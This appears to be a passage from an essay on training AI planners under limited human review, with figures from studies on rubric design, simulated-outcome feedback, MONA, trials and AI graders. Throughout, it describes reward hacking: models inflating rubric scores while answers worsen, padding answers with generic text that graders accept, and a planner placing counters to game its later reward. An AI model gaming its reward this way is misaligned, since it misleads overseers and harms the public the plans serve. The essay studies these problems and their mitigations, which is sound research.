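The nurses' hours cost 2 and bring a benefit of 5 if the planner is right. If it is wrong, the authority loses the wages but does no further harm, so the board should keep the hours if it thinks the planner has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. Now suppose the planner wants to close the district's only maternity ward, again without an explanation. Closing it costs nothing and promises a benefit of 5, but risks a harm of 50, so the board would need to be about 91 percent sure that the planner is right. Much of the difference comes from how easily each decision can be reversed. The authority can change a nurse's timetable next month, but it would struggle to reopen the ward once the midwives had found other jobs.

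The planner's record is the best evidence for *p*. If people have checked *n* similar, independent claims and all of them were right, the board can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. The planner would need about 33 correct claims in a row to support closing the maternity ward. A bus planner could build such a record in a few years, but a planner that works on clinic mergers probably never will.

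### Rubrics that are harder to exploit

For most decisions, then, reviewers will keep asking for things they can check, and many will use a rubric. The training experiments showed how models can raise a rubric score while the quality of their answers falls. Two recent methods keep the rubric's content but change how it turns into a reward.

Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur from task to task. A model can learn to satisfy this one everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counters this by hiding a new random share of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is better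 in many ways usually scores well whichever criteria remain.

They trained small Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with a cheap AI grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader also scored the models' answers to a separate set of questions. These are the stronger grader's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria hidden at each step | Medical, best score | Medical, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
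|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria barely changed the best score a model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. On science questions, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. Developers would have done better to stop training at the peak, but they could find the peak only by using the stronger grader, which costs twenty times as much as the cheap one.

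Hiding 60 percent of the criteria made the medical model slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, and the stronger grader can make mistakes too.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent one-half chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised the stronger grader's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. One of their rubrics, for a question about the age at which children usually get a common elbow injury, shows why duplicates are open to exploitation. One of its sixteen criteria gave credit for the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

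*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to graders summing separate criteria, which lets a model make up for missing the most important one by satisfying several easy ones. A model trained on summed criteria answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for that case.

The proposed alternative, a *protocol-level rubric*, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all its criteria. Each dimension also has a failure clause, which cancels that credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

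Suppose a rubric for the clinic merger has ten equal criteria, four of them about emergencies. A plan that misses only one emergency criterion scores 9 out of 10 under simple addition. If the four emergency criteria form one dimension, which a plan passes only by meeting all four, it scores 6.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same medical criteria. An AI grader then scored its answers on two sets of criteria. The first measures coverage, the kind of score that training raises. Physicians wrote the second set, which was not used in training, to assess whether an answer gets the important decision right.

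| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The lower length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so long answers can't fully explain it. A single overall score for the same list worked about as well as the protocol-level rubric, which somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that overall judgement loses less than a checklist.

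Every version in the table that had trained on the criteria still did much worse than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. The dimension scores are still added together, so writing more still raises the total.

The model did better when the researchers trained it to copy a published set of example answers, with no reward. It scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria. Imitation does not train a model to find whatever a grader likes. But it lowered a larger model's score on a hard set of science questions by 12 points. Planners would also need good examples, so someone would have to know which past clinic mergers had turned out well.

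Neither kind of rubric can reward a benefit that no criterion mentions or no grader can detect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that grouping affects only what the criteria name. If the board added a criterion about the nurses' contact with families, the grader would still have to judge from the description whether the plan preserved that contact. However, better rubrics might help the families indirectly, because a planner that gets less reward for adding listed features has less reason to take money from unlisted ones.

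### Asking what the description leaves out

The board could also require every plan to end with a list of important things the description does not show. This would help most with effects the board has never thought of. For example, one line about several closures straining the same ambulances would give the board something to investigate. The requirement would also change how the board sees warnings, because a draft without any would look incomplete.

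But the list would then be one more thing for the reviewer to score. The easiest way to produce one is to write a paragraph that fits any plan, such as one saying that some effects on local communities may be hard to quantify. An experiment in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) suggests that AI graders are likely to accept this. It used 1,000 medical answers that a grader had credited with meeting a particular criterion. Another model deleted everything the criterion required and left only general statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent.

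In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader counted the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon had the grader score each criterion on three things: whether the answer satisfied it, whether the required content was present, and whether there was evidence for it. Only the lowest score counted. As part of a larger training method, this improved accuracy on a test about medical research by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model.

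The board could apply the same idea to the list by requiring each entry to say who might be affected, where, and how someone could find out. An entry such as "Ambulance cover in the northern villages on winter weekends; compare the January dispatch logs" is much harder to paste into every plan than a remark about local communities. But the planner may then drop considerations it can describe only vaguely. The board's staff would also have to follow up the entries, and ten entries at half a day each would take a working week. If an alarming entry usually leads the board to reject the plan, training will favour milder entries.

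### Judging by results

With all of these changes, the reviewer still decides before the outcome is known. *RLHS* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which evaluators see a simulation of what follows from an AI system's advice before they rate it. A shopper who rates an assistant right after its recommendation may rate it highly because it said the cheapest product has the feature she needs. If she first sees a simulation in which she buys the product and finds the feature missing, she'll give a lower rating, and training will then discourage the false claim.

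In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this kind of feedback benefited users significantly more than immediate ratings did. Users also remained highly satisfied, and there was evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

In the clinic merger, if the planner can predict hospital admissions with and without the nurses' village hours, those predictions could go into a simulated third year that the board reads before it votes. Information that the planner had but did not act on would then affect its score. Of the changes considered here, this one answers premise 5 most directly.

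However, the board couldn't check the original promise, and it can't check the simulated third year either. A simulator that leaves out the combined load on the ambulances will show a smoothly running health centre. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated causes over a long period. If the planner also supplies the predictions during training, it may learn to predict whatever gets its plans approved, so it would be safer to use a separate, frozen copy for the predictions.

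By contrast, *MONA* (2025) warns that training on outcomes can teach a system to exploit its reward over several steps. Suppose a city rewards an AI bus planner for high passenger numbers. In January the planner decides where to install passenger counters, in March it redraws the routes, and in June the city reads the counters. A planner trained on the June figures can learn to put the counters at stops that its March routes will make busy. The city's transit director may see nothing wrong with either step.

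In ordinary reinforcement learning, the planner's January choice gets credit for everything that follows:

credit for January = reward in January + reward in March + reward in June

MONA replaces the later rewards with the reviewer's own estimate, made at the time, of how much the step will help:

credit for January = reward in January + the director's estimate of its later value

High passenger numbers in June then don't reinforce the placing of the counters. Training gives the planner no incentive to learn a strategy that the director doesn't understand, because she won't rate it any higher. The planner can still win her approval with a single step that only looks useful, but *MONA* treats this kind of exploitation as the easier one to address.

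The method therefore makes premise 2 a rule of training. If the director doesn't see why a timetable needs spare minutes between two buses, the planner gets no reward for including them, however many passengers catch their connection. No setting can both reward benefits the reviewer didn't foresee, as simulated hindsight does, and withhold reward for tricks she didn't foresee, as MONA does, because she can't tell a hidden benefit from a hidden trick when she makes the decision.

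Developers can choose how much of a system's foresight comes from later rewards and how much from the reviewer. A sensible balance depends on who controls the measurement. If the planner helps decide where the counters go, it is safer to rely on the director's foresight than on the June figures. Hospital admissions recorded by another organisation are harder for the planner to manipulate, so training could rely on them more.

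### Trying part of the plan first

A small trial is a compromise. The city could run the new timetable on one line for three months, or the health authority could close two clinics before deciding about the other six. The reviewer would still use her own judgement to approve each stage in advance, but she would see the results of one stage before approving the next. If spare minutes kept passengers happy, she could extend them to other lines without learning exactly why they work.

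Some evidence suggests that AI systems make good use of the results they receive. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model read the results before designing the next. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Its estimated advantage of 2.3 times is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The experiments also finished within five days, whereas a clinic merger takes years to show its effects.

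Trials are much worse at detecting systemic effects, which may appear only when the whole plan is in place. Suppose 900 emergency calls come in during a three-month trial that closes one clinic. At the rates in the earlier ambulance example, no ambulance would be free for about 12 of them, compared with about 7 if every clinic stayed open. Chance could easily produce a difference of 5, so the board might reasonably conclude that closures are harmless. But with five clinics closed, no ambulance would be free for about 56 of the 900 calls.

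Reviewers can also draw the trial site at random. If developers have reinforced plans that pass their trials, a planner that chooses the site can pick the village where its plan is most likely to succeed, even without dishonest intent. The delay caused by a trial is harder to avoid. While the trial lasts, the authority has to run old and new clinics side by side, and patients who would have benefited from a good plan have to wait.

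### AI graders as reviewers

An AI grader could read all 4,500 daily bus trips that the transport director has no time to check. This would ease the shortage of reading time more than any other change, but it is unclear whether the grader would judge a whole plan as a good human reviewer does.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers on 32 one-page research proposals. For each of eight projects, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote one proposal and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote one. Four physicists and two newer models scored all the proposals from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

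| Reviewer | Average for AI-written proposals | Average for human-written proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The AI graders gave AI-written proposals about a point more than human-written ones, but the physicists did not. On average, each AI grader scored the AI-written proposals higher than the human-written one in all eight projects, whereas the physicists scored the human-written one higher in five. A funder that used either AI grader to pick one proposal per project would have picked an AI-written one every time. The AI graders did not favour proposals written by their own company's models.

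The gap was widest for clarity and resource planning, and about half as wide for choice of methods and feasibility. The two graders also correctly identified whether each proposal was written by a human or an AI. They recognised human writing by details such as concrete ranges for a laser's energy, or a cautious plan to test a method on simulations before using real data. They recognised AI writing by its uniform five-part structure, round-number timelines and a standard step about managing risks. Yet they gave the AI proposals higher scores. They seem to have preferred a clear format to signs of practical experience.

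Liu and colleagues call the difference a bias because it was absent from the human scores, but it may not be a mistake, since human scores can also be wrong. The four physicists often disagreed with one another, and nobody carried out the projects to see which proposals were best. The physicists were also among the study's authors.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a related skill, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote all the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. On 92 pairs where the researchers' preferences were strong and confident, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Two other models, Opus 5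 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The test's set-up may have lowered the models' scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable used little reasoning and no web search. The test also measures agreement with people who had read untested proposals, and Si and colleagues found that such readers miss weaknesses that become obvious once someone carries out the idea. So a low score does not prove that a model would choose worse projects, but it does mean that a city can't assume an AI grader can replace its reviewers. If developers trained a planner on that grader's scores, the plans would move towards whatever the grader scores highly, and nobody has a good account of what that is.

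The work on TASTE also suggests that human reviewers could benefit from discussing their disagreements. At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. This rose to 68 percent after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements had arisen because one person had misread a proposal. A health board could hold similar discussions by extending its meetings, but agreement among its members would not show that they had noticed the ambulances.

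### Leaving some decisions to the planner

The board could also decline to judge part of the plan. It might set the budget and the safety rules, then let the planner assign 5 percent of staff hours as it sees fit. The board would see the same total in every draft, whether the nurses spent those hours in the villages or at the new centre. The visible cost of those hours would therefore not differ between drafts, and premise 4 would no longer apply to them. The planner would also have more use for information it can't prove, like Stein's manager of a small bank, who can act on what he learns about a borrower without convincing anyone above him.

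The reserve removes the pressure to drop the visits, but it does not give the planner a reason to provide them. A planner that cares only about approval might spend the hours on anything. One that cares even modestly about the families' welfare could use them well, because the score gives it no reason to do otherwise. The board can't verify that motive from a description, but it can limit the damage. If the planner wastes the whole reserve, the authority loses 5 percent of its staff hours. The rules could also exclude decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling buildings or signing long contracts.

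This reduces accountability. If the nurses visit one village and neglect another, the neglected families can't trace that to a decision by any board member. The members can say they approved only the total, and voters can't remove the planner. Publishing a record of how the planner used the hours would let people complain and let the board shrink the reserve next year. But if the planner's developers then train it to keep its reserve, they will again be rewarding work that looks good when described, and an hour of vaccinations will look better in the record than an hour at a school gate.
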